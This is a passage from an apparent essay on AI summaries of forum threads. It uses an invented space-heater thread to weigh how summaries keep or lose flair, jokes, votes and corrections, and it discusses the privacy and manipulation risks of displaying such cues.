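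The summary with context has 71 words, counting each number as one, 33 more than the summary without it. Most of the extra words give the scores and show which comment answers which. Keeping the electrician's flair takes only two words, "labelled 'Electrician'", and marking the joke takes little more than the word "jokes".

A tool with less space could leave out the exact scores and the two comments that hardly anyone supported:

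> The highest-scoring comments warn against running a space heater from an extension cord, and the top one does so jokingly. A user labelled "Electrician" says to use the wall socket. One user says they have done it for years, but another replied that doing so burned their garage.

This takes 46 words, eight more than the original. It is probably the better choice for a question about fire risk, but someone who wanted to know how many people run heaters this way would miss the other two.

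The six comments contain only 31 words, so it is best to print the whole thread. A summary becomes worthwhile when there are hundreds of comments, but then it can't give each one a clause, so the tool has to select which speakers and corrections to include.

The new wording also makes a mistake more misleading. If the tool treated the joke as serious, the summary would describe the comment with the most points as approving of the plan, which is more persuasive than an unweighted "some users say". The tool also needs the flair, scores and reply links as data, and the model may need instructions on how to use them.

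### What readers have tried

The table compares the remedies by the context they keep and the evidence that they help readers.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What readers can still miss | Evidence from readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's forum previews | The writer's words and a handle or community name | Flair, votes and replies | Google's announcement reports none for this feature |
| Wikum's layered summaries | The reply tree, and the full comments once opened | Anything they don't open | Better ratings from 13 readers, but no clear gain in memory |
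| A table of contents for a thread | A route to the comments on each topic | How much support each view has | Users found it valuable for exploring |
| Summary beside the original comments | The full comments | Anything they don't read | 21 people discussed a static mock-up |
| Verified professions without names | Part of the speaker's identity | Votes, replies and norms | Only a proposal, from *Disentangling Threads* |
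| The rewritten heater summary | Flair, joke, correction and votes | Comments it has no room for | None, since it is an invented example |

All of these designs handle norms poorly. The rewritten summary explains one joke but leaves out that joking about risky plans is normal on that forum. Adding a sentence from the moderators about how people talk there might help, but it would make the summary longer.

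### Exposure and fake cues

Every remedy that identifies the speaker also exposes them. Taking a patient's post out of a support group can breach contextual integrity, and showing the username makes the exposure worse. If the site links usernames to earlier posts, a stranger can then read the patient's other posts.

Leaving out a username only partly protects the poster, because anyone can search for a distinctive quotation or follow the link. *Disentangling Threads*, for example, blurs usernames in its screenshot to protect people's privacy, but its reference list includes the original poster's username and a link to the thread.

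Exposure could also make the comments worse. The interviewees valued forums partly because anonymity encourages candour, and the researchers cite earlier work showing that people are more willing to share opinions anonymously. But they also cite evidence that identifying commenters can improve a discussion. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the forum. A nurse, for example, might be happy to be named beside advice on bandages but not beside a complaint about an employer.

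The researchers suggest showing verified professions, or patterns in a user's contributions, without revealing identities. This would give readers of the heater summary most of what they need, since they need to know the electrician's trade but not the name. Somebody would still have to check the profession, as the moderators of r/science do. In a small community, even "a midwife" may identify one person. Asking people before displaying their details would be fairer, but many old comments belong to users who have left. The new tools described in Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* are, as the title indicates, for site owners rather than the people who post there.

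Displaying cues also gives people more reason to fake them. If Google displayed handles under "Expert Advice", the companies that r/biohackers accused of posting to influence AI answers would have another reason to choose handles that sound like doctors' names. Anyone can invent a handle, but flair that moderators have checked is harder to fake. A tool could show only verified labels, though this would hide honest experts on forums that don't check.

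Showing scores has a similar drawback, because it rewards anyone who can buy or organize votes. Goyal and colleagues point out that even honest votes partly reflect how people write. *Reddit AI Search Picks Already-Popular Comments, Audit Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that Reddit Answers also favours formal comments and tends to pass over accounts of personal experience. The tool already tends to select high-scoring comments, so printing their scores would help them a second time. Broad labels such as "widely supported" would hide small differences that may be due to luck, but they wouldn't bring back a good comment that the tool had left out.

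Corrections can also be abused. A summary that always placed a reply beside the claim it disputed would have kept the garage owner's warning, but it would give the same prominence to a seller's false correction of a customer's complaint. Because false objections also sway readers, a tool that keeps corrections has to assess their accuracy, or at least show whether anyone replied to them.
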